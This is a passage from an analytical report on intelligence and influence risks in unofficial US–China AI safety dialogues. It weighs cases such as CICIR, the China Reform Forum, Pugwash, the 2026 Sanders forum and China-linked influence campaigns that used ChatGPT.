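The best-known Chinese think tank with intelligence ties is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which studies foreign affairs, mainly the United States. The main public account of it is *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the Open Source Center, a US government office that analyzed foreign media. Aftergood noted in *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (2011) that the government did not intend to publish the profile, which became known through the *Washington Times*.

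The Open Source Center described CICIR as an affiliate of the MSS, a connection that Chinese media rarely mentioned. The center's best evidence was a 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, that called CICIR "subordinate" to the ministry. Geng Huichang, the minister of state security at the time of the profile, had been CICIR's president from 1990 to 1993. The American scholar David Shambaugh had written that the MSS paid most of CICIR's bills.

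Other evidence was weaker. The Open Source Center used only media sources and did not check its work with other US agencies. The more dramatic details, such as the claim that the MSS checked secret intelligence against CICIR's research before reporting to China's leaders, came from a Hong Kong magazine that the Center considered prone to sensationalism. The Center found no other senior MSS official who had worked at CICIR.

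The Center for Strategic and International Studies calls CICIR "a top think tank under the Ministry of State Security" in *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR)*, and the affiliation itself is not in serious dispute.

The profile's main text describes research, publishing and meetings with foreigners, but no case of CICIR staff recruiting a visitor. In 2011 CICIR had about 380 employees, including 150 research fellows or associate fellows. It hosted foreign ambassadors, including the American one, and openly stated that it sent its research to "relevant government departments". Anyone who speaks to a CICIR scholar should expect the MSS to hear about it, but has no reason to assume that the scholar is a spy.

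CICIR also takes part in talks on AI. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) runs the dialogue with Brookings, and its *Interim Report* on the dialogue (2024) lists the CISS team. The list includes Liu Chong, who directed CICIR's Institute of International Security, two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University, and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

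Any American participant could look up Liu's employer and decide what to say with that in mind. The unnamed members are harder to judge. The American participants may know who these members are, but outsiders cannot tell whether the members wanted privacy for political, personal or professional reasons.

A think tank can also be a front for an intelligence service. Alex Joske, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told Kuo in *‘Spies and Lies’* that an MSS bureau had run a Beijing think tank called the China Reform Forum since its founding. Undercover officers used the forum to meet foreign scholars and diplomats, and the US embassy treated many of these officers as sources. Joske said the officers had tried to blackmail or corrupt some of the scholars they met. This is one researcher's finding, untested in court, but it is the most direct claim that the MSS used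 ordinary academic meetings to recruit foreigners.

### What a phone can give away

An AI researcher's phone or laptop may hold far more than the researcher would say at a meeting, including unpublished results, private messages and passwords for a company's internal systems. Someone left alone with the device in a hotel room for a few minutes could copy its contents or install spyware. Spyware poses a further risk because the researcher may connect the infected device to the company's network after returning home.

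The Mallory case shows how much a copied phone can reveal, although in this case the FBI made the copy, with his consent, at a meeting in May 2017 and then returned the phone. Mallory had believed that the phone deleted his secret messages, but some appeared on the screen while he was demonstrating it, and technicians later recovered more from the copy.

Border officers can also inspect devices. When Mallory returned from Shanghai in April 2017, American customs officers told him that they could search the electronic devices of anyone entering the country. Chinese visitors to a dialogue in the United States run the same risk. Because of it, Yeo's handlers told him to leave his phone and notebooks behind when he traveled there.

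### Why the lack of a known case proves little

There appears to be no public case, charged or proven, of a spy using an AI safety dialogue to recruit someone or steal information. This is some evidence in the dialogues' favor, since critics have had years to find one. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had held 13 rounds by November 2025, and more than 30 people attended the latest, in Dubai, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

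But successful espionage rarely becomes public. Yeo worked for Chinese intelligence for four or five years before his arrest. John Demers, who then headed the Justice Department's national security division, acknowledged in WABE's *People Are Looking At Your LinkedIn Profile. They Might Be Chinese Spies* that some investigations had not yet led to charges and that there were other Chinese spies the United States didn't know about. A participant who turns down a suspicious offer may tell only an employer or the FBI, and a researcher who reveals a company's unpublished ideas over dinner may not realize that anything has gone wrong.

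The lack of public cases is probably good evidence against recruitment on a large scale, but poor evidence against a few attempts. To illustrate with invented numbers, if intelligence officers had seriously tried to recruit 5 participants, and each attempt had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of seeing no public case would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 50 such attempts, it would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

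### Chinese fears of leaks and recruitment

Chinese authorities have similar fears about contact with Americans. In early 2025 they were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Timsina (2025), *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. They feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips, as many in China believe happened to Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at America's request.

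Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province gave this advice, which was not a formal ban, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* added that people who went anyway had to report in detail on whom they had met. All these accounts rest on the *Journal*'s unnamed sources. If they are accurate, the rule meant to protect Chinese secrets also gave the authorities a record of what Americans had told Chinese visitors.

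The MSS has warned the public about foreign spies much more openly since July 31, 2023, when it launched an account on WeChat, China's main messaging app. According to Greitens (2025) in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, the account's first post called on the whole of society to help catch spies and promised rewards for reporting them. Later posts described American espionage cases and warned that "The Bourne Supremacy is all around us". The ministry also published a comic series for young people.

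Most of these warnings concern foreign spying in general, but some involve study abroad. In August 2023 the ministry said that it had caught a defense-industry employee surnamed Zeng, and that a CIA officer at the US embassy in Rome had befriended him while he was studying in Italy. By the ministry's account, the officer offered Zeng money and help moving his family to the United States in return for military secrets. This account closely resembles the American cases, but the ministry published no evidence that outsiders could check.

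The stricter rules have also hurt academic work. China widened its legal definition of espionage in 2023, and Greitens found that foreign researchers lost access to some Chinese data as the authorities enforced the new law. A Chinese scholar who helps a foreign colleague find statistics may now worry about breaking the law.

These fears have some basis. Greitens wrote that shortly before Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, Chinese authorities had reportedly broken up a large network of American informants in China, some of them inside the MSS. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials said that official AI talks offered valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official could cite this argument for holding talks as a reason to avoid them.

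In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the commission's first visit to China in seven years. The commissioners met Chinese officials, think-tank experts and business representatives, but few of the leading technology firms they had asked to see, and none of the largest. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, called this "itself a data point", as Razdan reported in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (2026).

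Analysts told Razdan that it reflected Beijing becoming more selective about AI diplomacy, but they were inferring the motive. The companies had their own reasons to be careful. The commission was gathering material for a report to Congress on China's military, economic and technological development, and the visit coincided with American accusations that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had improperly used Anthropic's models.

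### Other ways AI knowledge reaches a rival

A government that wants a rival's AI secrets can seek them without sending anyone to a conference, and each of the main alternatives gives it something different.

| Route | What a rival can get | What the rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Internal files and code, possibly a complete model | A way into the company's network |
| Insiders | Internal files, plus someone who can explain them | An employee willing to steal |
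| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities, but not its code or design | Access to the model and many of its answers |
| Open publication | Methods, results and sometimes whole models | People who can understand and reproduce the work |
| Unofficial dialogue | Remarks, hints and personal contacts | A seat at the meeting |

China is good at hacking. Greitens noted that American agencies have repeatedly blamed sophisticated attacks on groups tied to China's Ministry of State Security. Analysts also link the ministry to Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that broke into major US telephone companies. Attackers who can get into a national telephone network may also be able to get into an AI company.

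Insiders can take a lot of information at once. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole thousands of pages of confidential information about its AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The material included hardware blueprints and details of the software Google uses to train large language models, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reported. Ding also founded a company in Shanghai and, according to the State Department, claimed it could reproduce Google's infrastructure.

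In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To commit economic espionage, a person must intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft will do so. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. He wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, and that Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

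The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal on the espionage counts. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Ding, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

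Prosecutors therefore proved a large theft of AI technology but not that it served the Chinese state. The stolen material included thousands of pages of blueprints, more than any participant could pass on orally in a two-day dialogue.

NPR reported American accusations, which China denies, that Chinese companies used distillation, training their own models on the answers of American ones. If the accusations are true, the companies got more from those answers than they could plausibly have learned at a safety meeting. Published research is also cheap and legal to use, though it leaves out what companies keep secret.

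### What a dialogue adds for a spy

A dialogue lets a rival ask questions. Published papers mostly describe methods that worked, but an engineer may mention over coffee that her team spent six months on a promising idea and gave up. That remark could save a competitor from repeating the work. An insider could also provide such knowledge, but a dialogue participant might do so without meaning any harm.

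A dialogue gives intelligence services little extra help in finding possible recruits. Demers explained that Chinese intelligence officers often make first contact over the internet because working inside the United States exposes them to the FBI. *Covert Connections*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, similarly describes spying through LinkedIn as low-cost and low-risk. One fake job advertisement brought Yeo more than ten times as many names as there were people at the Dubai meeting.

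A dialogue is more useful for getting to know particular people. A senior scientist or former official may ignore a stranger's message on LinkedIn but answer an email from someone they sat next to in Shanghai. Repeated meetings also give an intelligence officer time to notice who is short of money or unhappy at work. If the meeting is in China, Chinese intelligence services don't have to arrange a trip to get the participants there.

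The danger is therefore greatest for the few participants who know a company's unpublished work or may soon return to government. It is also greater after a meeting than during it. Yeo's recruiters, for example, offered him money for a report after his talk in Beijing.

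## How governments use dialogues to influence another country's policy

A government may care more about what a foreign guest believes and later tells officials at home than about the guest's secrets. Much of the effort to shape those beliefs is ordinary diplomacy. Governments everywhere pay for conferences and fly in speakers, hoping their guests will leave with a more favorable view of the host country. An influence operation is harder to recognize because its organizers conceal part of it.

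### Five ways to steer a dialogue

A government that controls who may speak can mislead foreigners without anyone telling a lie. Suppose 70 of a country's 100 experts on AI risk want strict limits on developers and 30 don't, and officials let only those 30 meet foreigners. Every speaker would be sincere, but the foreigners would get a false picture of expert opinion. Chinese scholars do need permission for much of their foreign contact. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specializes in China, reported that researchers at Chinese think tanks were struggling with increasingly strict approval procedures for travel and for meeting foreigners.

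A host can also reward friendly guests with access. A foreign China specialist needs visas, interviews and introductions to officials, and may tone down criticism to keep them. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, told a House subcommittee in September 2026 that Beijing "cannot simply command" an American university or think tank, so it offers access to markets, officials, data and research partners (IANS, *China targets US AI buildout*, 2026). It can punish those who resist with visa restrictions, market pressure and legal costs. In 2021 China imposed sanctions on the German think tank MERICS.

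A foreign sponsor who pays for flights, a venue or a research post can influence the recipient without dictating conclusions, because the recipient knows that the sponsor can stop paying. But sponsors also look for people who already agree with them, so a payment shows that the sponsor had an opportunity to influence the recipient but doesn't show whether the recipient's views changed.

A state can present its own position as the private opinion of a scholar. Listeners tend to trust a professor more than a government spokesman, and if five professors recommend the same idea, listeners may assume that each reached it independently when all five were following the same instruction. The government can also see how foreigners react to a proposal without committing itself to it.

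Foreign signatures make a joint statement more persuasive, so a government can use it as an endorsement, quoting the sentences it likes and ignoring the rest. A statement can also be slanted by omission, for example if it calls for cooperation on AI safety but leaves out military AI because one delegation wouldn't discuss it.

### Telling an influence operation from open persuasion

The content of an opinion is a poor guide to where it came from, because people often agree with a foreign government for their own reasons. An American who thinks data centers raise electricity bills may have reached that view by reading an electricity bill. A better test looks for three things:

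- Concealment: Someone hides who organizes the activity, who pays for it or whom the speakers work for. This differs from the Chatham House Rule, under which the people in the room still know whom they are talking to.
- Direction by a state: Officials tell the speakers what to say, or run the organization they speak for. A job at a state university is not enough to show this, and neither is agreement with official policy.
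- False presentation: The speakers pretend to be something they are not, such as an intelligence officer posing as a scholar, or they promote views that they know to be untrue.

An ambassador's speech meets only the second condition, so it is open persuasion. An anonymous donation from a private citizen meets only the first. When an activity meets all three, the case for calling it an influence operation is strong. Many real cases fall in between, such as a scholar who repeats official talking points under his own name without disclosing that officials supplied them. US law on foreign agents uses a different test.

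State direction is the hardest of the three to prove, because the evidence is usually in private instructions. A well-run operation may look exactly like an honest exchange until someone defects or leaks documents.

### The China Reform Forum and "peaceful rise"

According to Alex Joske, the China Reform Forum, the Ministry of State Security's think tank in Beijing, meets all three conditions. The forum recruited foreigners, but Joske told Kuo that the operation mainly sought to persuade outsiders that China would rise peacefully and inevitably liberalize. Zheng Bijian, a senior propaganda official who served as the forum's figurehead, put forward the theory of China's "peaceful rise". Undercover officers posed as reformers and offered to help foreign visitors meet Chinese leaders. Visitors came to see the forum as unusually well connected, which made its message more believable.

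Joske said that Washington adopted its policy of encouraging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" partly in response to contact with the forum. Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, introduced that phrase in a September 2005 speech, in which he mentioned having spent many hours talking with Zheng. But he also used the speech to press China on trade, North Korea and Iran, which Chinese propagandists would not have wanted. Many Americans already hoped that trade would make China freer, and Joske himself said the operation reinforced hopes people already had.

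Some scholars and policymakers still believe that China's leaders sincerely intended a peaceful rise and changed course when Xi Jinping came to power. If they are right, the intelligence officers' message was partly true. But the officers still deceived their visitors by lying about who they were, and the visitors would have listened differently had they known.

### The Iran Experts Initiative

In September 2023 the news site Semafor and Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, reported on Iranian diplomats' emails. According to the emails, Iran's foreign ministry started an "Iran Experts Initiative" in 2014, during negotiations over the country's nuclear program. The diplomats wanted to build ties with a few researchers of Iranian descent at Western think tanks and universities who could explain Iran's position in the Western press. Some of these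 researchers later advised or worked for the US government.

The most damaging emails showed researchers consulting Iranian officials. One researcher, who later worked at the Pentagon, asked an official's opinion on whether to accept invitations to events in Saudi Arabia and Israel. Another sent Iran's foreign minister a draft article for comment.

People and organizations named in the reports denied that Iran had directed anyone. The International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organization that employed some of the researchers, described the initiative as an informal platform where researchers from several institutions could meet Iranian officials. It said European institutions and one European government had paid for the initiative. The Pentagon said it had properly vetted its employee. None of the researchers appears to have been criminally charged over the initiative.

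The emails are good evidence of what the diplomats wanted but weaker evidence of what they achieved. Diplomats have reason to exaggerate their influence when reporting to superiors, and a researcher who wrote in favor of a nuclear agreement may have favored one anyway. Policy researchers also routinely ask officials to comment on drafts. Asking a foreign official which invitations to accept is harder to explain as research, although it is not the same as taking orders. The researchers could have avoided much of the suspicion by telling their readers about the initiative at the time.

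### Pugwash and Cyrus Eaton's money

The Pugwash conferences faced similar accusations during the Cold War, and their first sponsor's politics made them easy to believe. Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist, paid for the first meeting in July 1957 and hosted its 22 scientists in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. He also campaigned publicly for better relations with Moscow, befriended the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The organizers came to see his politics as an embarrassment and looked for other funding.

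In 1961 the staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a critical analysis of the Pugwash conferences. They argued that the Soviet government controlled its delegates and used the meetings for propaganda. The first charge was largely right. Historians later found in Soviet records that Communist Party officials had approved the delegates and given them instructions. But this does not show that Moscow controlled the conferences themselves. The Western scientists knew that their Soviet counterparts could not speak freely, and they wanted to meet people whom the Kremlin would listen to. The conferences later contributed to arms control.

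Eaton was a private citizen who spent his own money openly, so his funding is poor evidence of Soviet direction. It still did damage, because critics could describe the scientists as guests of a man with a Soviet prize. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash for many years, recalled that people in the West condemned anyone who went to talk peace with the Russians as a communist dupe. The damage did not always last. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks after taking part in the Moscow conference of late 1960.

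### What Chinese think tanks may say abroad

Chinese participants in today's dialogues also work under political supervision. MERICS divided more than 1,900 Chinese think tanks into three groups. "Official" ones are part of a government or Party body, "semi-official" ones belong to institutions such as universities, and "civil" ones are formally independent. The Tsinghua University centers that take part in AI dialogues would be semi-official. Such centers have more freedom than a ministry's own researchers, but their parent institutions oversee them. For example, the Party committee at Renmin University in Beijing can veto the activities of a well-known think tank there, though MERICS thought the committee probably had little effect on the choice of research topics.

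Since 2013 the Chinese Communist Party has pushed Chinese think tanks to promote its policies abroad as well as to advise it at home. MERICS found that the think tanks' statements to foreigners must align with official talking points, including at Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings. The think tanks rarely have to repeat those talking points word for word. They typically criticize the American-led international order, praise Chinese initiatives or warn foreigners against crossing Beijing's red lines.

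One of the study's examples is the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), which calls itself China's largest independent think tank. MERICS saw this independent image as useful to Beijing because CCG could explain official positions and test foreign reactions without risk to the government. It also noted that CCG's founder, Wang Huiyao, sat until 2021 on the council of an association guided by the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party body that cultivates allies outside the Party. MERICS acknowledged that this did not confirm a link between the department and CCG. CCG replied that it was neither a government nor a Party organization, and that its purpose was to improve communication between China and the world.

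Foreign listeners usually can't tell why a scholar dissents from government policy. Feng Yujun, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, consistently criticized Russia's invasion of Ukraine while Beijing stayed close to Moscow. MERICS offered three possible explanations for such cases: the scholar may be brave, the authorities may tolerate the criticism because it is useful to them, or they may have arranged it to make him more credible abroad.

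MERICS warned against treating all Chinese scholars as mouthpieces, and recommended that contact continue, with participants who know their counterparts' political duties. Its study is good evidence about the rules, but weaker evidence about how people behave in closed meetings, for which it relied partly on anecdotes. It focused mainly on Europe, and none of its four case studies was about AI.

### The Sanders forum

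On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont chaired a panel of about 75 minutes at the US Capitol on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. Unlike in a typical Track 2 meeting, a serving senator ran the panel and anyone could watch the livestream. It still led to the most prominent American dispute over whether talking to Chinese experts about AI safety helps Beijing.

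Two of the four speakers worked in North America: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The other two, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Some hostile coverage could easily have led readers to think the two had traveled to Washington. Townhall's opinion column *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026) described Sanders as hosting "two top Chinese AI officials".

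Xue and Zeng are academics who also advise the Chinese government. Xue is a professor at Tsinghua and chairs an expert committee on AI governance under China's Ministry of Science and Technology. He also advises the State Council, China's cabinet, as a counsellor. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has worked on the same expert committee. Calling them "officials" therefore overstates their position, but Sanders's word "scientists" leaves out their government roles. Xue's field is also science policy rather than AI research. In his opening thanks, Sanders mentioned only their institutions. Xue brought up the committee himself while explaining Chinese regulation.

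Zeng was more alarmed than Xue. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he reminded the audience that he, Xue and Tegmark had supported a public statement calling for a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He said nobody had a practical way to keep such a system safe, and argued that a completely safe AI may be mathematically impossible and that AI should never make decisions about nuclear weapons. But he also said a superintelligence might turn out to be "super altruistic".

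Xue described international AI governance as fragmented, which he blamed on uncertainty about the risks, the speed of technical change and geopolitical rivalry. He called the idea of a US–China race an "inaccurate narrative", since companies from other countries could overtake both. He proposed "safe zones" in which the two countries would develop safety standards and protocols together, and wanted them to help poorer countries gain access to AI. When Sanders asked about Chinese regulation, Xue presented it as balanced and adaptable, though he conceded that it had "weaknesses and problems here and there".

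Some of this is what Beijing would want an American audience to hear. Xue's favorable account of Chinese regulation and his wish to share AI with poorer countries fit the pattern MERICS described, in which scholars praise Chinese policy to foreigners. But remarks scripted by officials would probably not have included a call to halt superintelligence, because a halt would also bind China's own developers. In the transcribed remarks, neither man asks the United States to stop building data centers or loosen its controls on chip exports.

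The criticism began before the event. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent added that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security", as quoted by the liberal blog Crooks and Liars (2026). Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel* reported that Crawford made the comments in a Fox Business interview and noted that there was no public finding of an intelligence breach.

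Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but considered them overstated. He said Americans should discuss child safety and job losses, but should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" to do so. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board called the senator's idea of AI cooperation a dangerous fantasy. It also noted that Xue and Zeng had argued for involving the United Nations, where China has more say than it does in Washington.

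On the day of the event, Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). In July, Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing formal talks on AI and that Bessent was expected to lead the American delegation. Sanders then claimed vindication, writing in a post, "Better late than never" (Webull, *Bernie Sanders Says Critics Were Wrong After Report Reveals US-China AI Talks*).

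Sen. Bernie Sanders was partly vindicated when Bessent opened the official dialogue in September, since the administration no longer thought that discussing AI safety with China was itself a mistake. But Bessent could negotiate on the government's behalf and decide what to offer, whereas a senator's public panel gives Chinese speakers an American audience without obtaining anything from Beijing in return. Their aims also differed. In May, his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* had called for progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence, while Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of dangerous incidents.

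The forum did produce one small example of a joint statement used as an endorsement. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), an account of the evening from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reported that American and Chinese scholars had "issued a joint warning". All four speakers thought AI could be catastrophic, but each answered Sanders's questions separately, and Zeng openly disagreed with Krueger about how a superintelligence would treat humans. Xue heads the institute, and its excerpts from the discussion included only his exchanges with Sanders.

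### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's case against the forum

Three weeks after the forum, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign" in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). It attributed the campaign to three sources: Chinese and Russian state media; American nonprofits that receive money from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai; and European billionaires who fund environmental groups.

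Its evidence about Xue and Zeng consisted mainly of their appearances in Chinese state media. Zeng wrote a 2022 article for *China Daily* that used one of Xi's foreign-policy slogans. Xue gave an interview in February 2025 to CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, which introduced his comments as showing that American chip restrictions were counterproductive. These appearances are good evidence that both men are willing to promote Chinese policy to foreigners, but they don't show that anyone in Beijing told them what to say to Sanders.

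The Bitcoin Policy Institute also made mistakes about the forum. It claimed that Xue had repeated his argument against export controls there, but the transcript of his remarks contains no such argument. It dated the CGTN interview to less than three months before the forum, but the interview took place 14 months before. It presented the panel as advice to the United States "on slowing its own AI buildout", although the only slowdown either man recommended in the transcript concerned superintelligence and applied to everyone. The panel cannot have inspired Sanders's bill to halt new data centers, because he had introduced it a month earlier.

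The Institute wrote that "none of this is hidden", since anyone could trace each part of the campaign through public records. This weakens the claim that the forum was covert, though the Institute meant it to strengthen the accusation. The charge of concealment is more serious for the Singham network. In 2023 the *New York Times* found that its groups had interviewed one another's representatives without disclosing their ties. Several congressional committees have investigated the network, but by May 2026 no group in it had faced charges under the foreign-agent law. The Institute did not show that the network helped organize the Sanders forum.

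The Institute has its own interests in this debate. It campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure, which Sanders's bill would restrict. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, had been chief speechwriter to Bessent, one of the forum's leading critics. Before that, he was public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company. These connections are relevant by the Institute's own standard that readers should know who is behind a campaign. The Institute disclosed them on the same page, and they don't make Lyman's claims false.

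Lyman was more careful when he testified to the House subcommittee in September. He said there was a foreign campaign against American AI, but that Americans also had "genuine concerns" about data centers. He cited a network of about 200,000 suspected fake Chinese accounts that the social media platform X had disclosed in August. By his own figures, about 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted against data centers.

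### The covert campaigns that OpenAI found

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) gives much firmer evidence of covert activity. The company banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote their instructions in Chinese, hid their location and asked for English posts to publish under false identities.

The first group posed as Americans from various backgrounds and complained that AI data centers were raising household electricity bills. For example, they asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the prices that a power grid operator pays for generating capacity, and posted them on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI concluded that the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. They uploaded a work report that described how to build believable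 accounts and avoid detection.

The second group produced cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They specified that the cartoons should show Trump but not Xi. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a website with comments. OpenAI could not establish which organization these users worked for.

Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that neither campaign appeared to have been effective. OpenAI found no sign that the first had spread beyond the campaign's own accounts, and most of the posts from the second received little or no response. The Chinese Embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment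 dissent over tariffs*.

OpenAI needs data centers and was a target of accounts linked to the second campaign, so it had a reason to publicize these findings. However, it had the users' own instructions as direct evidence, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute had no such evidence for the forum. The campaigns concerned data centers and tariffs, and OpenAI described no attempt to use an AI safety dialogue.

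### What the cases show about safety dialogues

| Case | Concealment | Direction by a state | False presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Reform Forum, according to Joske | Yes, the ministry hid its control | Yes | Yes, officers posed as reformist scholars |
| Iran Experts Initiative | Partly, since readers did not know of it | Officials' emails suggest an attempt; those accused deny direction | Not shown |
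| Cold War Pugwash | Partly, since Soviet instructions were secret | Yes for Soviet delegates, not shown for Western ones | Partly, where Soviet delegates claimed to speak freely |
| Sanders forum | No, the event and the speakers' posts were public | Not shown | Not shown |
| Campaigns found by OpenAI | Yes | Probable in the first, unclear in the second | Yes, users posed as Americans |

There appears to be no public evidence that a government has secretly run an AI safety dialogue or dictated one of its joint statements. The most serious case against the dialogues is indirect. China has probably used a think tank before as cover for influencing foreigners, it limits what its scholars may say abroad, and people in China have covertly tried to turn Americans against AI data centers. Given all this, it may be reasonable to expect Beijing to try to influence safety dialogues too.

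But Chinese participants who stay within official limits are not necessarily deceiving anyone. Americans who know about the limits can treat what they hear as a guide to Chinese policy, much as the Western scientists at Pugwash did. The risk is greater when participants hide their affiliations.

Even an honest dialogue could benefit China more than the United States. American scientists who return from a meeting convinced that superintelligence is too dangerous to build can lobby Congress and write in newspapers. Their Chinese colleagues may agree but have no comparable way to pressure Beijing. If the meetings slowed only American developers, China would benefit even if nobody had planned it. This objection doesn't depend on any secret operation, so disclosure would not answer it. The main reply is that Chinese scientists can influence their government through advisory posts such as Xue's,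 though critics hold those same posts against them.

### What an accusation costs

An unproven accusation of serving China can still harm safety advocates. The Sanders forum drew several. Joe Grogan, a former adviser to Trump, wrote in a Townhall column that "one might wonder whose side he's really on". In the Washington Examiner opinion article *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), the attorney Michael Rosen called Sanders a "useful idiot" and suggested that Beijing was orchestrating a campaign against data centers through him. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* described him as working with people closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party. All three relied on the forum's guest list rather than evidence of an instruction or a payment.

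Sanders can survive such attacks because he has a national following and his own voters. A young researcher who hopes to work in government is more vulnerable. A dialogue might offer her interesting conversations and a small chance of reducing a global danger, but an article linking her to the Party could come up in future job interviews. She might sensibly decline the invitation even if she thought the meeting worthwhile. Nobody appears to have measured how often researchers decline for this reason.

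The suspicion can also spread to people who have never met a Chinese official, such as critics of data centers, whose views covert Chinese accounts have promoted. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, avoided making this connection when he responded to OpenAI's findings. In House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), he condemned Chinese attempts to exploit the debate but said there were "legitimate questions about data centers". If less careful politicians dismiss real complaints as Chinese propaganda, the campaign will have damaged the American debate even though it persuaded almost nobody.

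Some safety advocates stress their toughness toward China. In the Axios article *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said the Chinese Communist Party was "obviously" an adversary and that Washington should negotiate from strength. His group tries to persuade conservatives that AI safety and competition with China both matter. Steinhauser may believe this, but it is also a safer position in Washington than Sanders's.

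Fear of accusations probably also affects who attends. Retired officials and professors with secure jobs have less to lose than serving officials and employees of AI companies. If those serving officials and employees stayed away, the risk of leaks would fall, but the dialogues would lose the people best able to act on what was discussed.

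## How unofficial talks send confusing or contradictory signals

Unofficial talks can do harm even if nobody leaks a secret or hides a motive. Someone may report a participant's honest remark to the other government, and officials there may draw the wrong conclusion about what their rival will do.

### Four ways a message goes wrong

Listeners often overestimate a speaker's authority. Suppose a retired American official tells a Chinese professor over dinner that Washington might relax its chip controls in return for inspections of data centers. The professor writes a summary for Beijing, and an official there shortens it. The minister who receives it reads that the Americans are offering a deal, when the retired official only said what he thought Washington might do. Everyone who passes the message on has a reason to exaggerate, because an offer is more impressive to report than an opinion.

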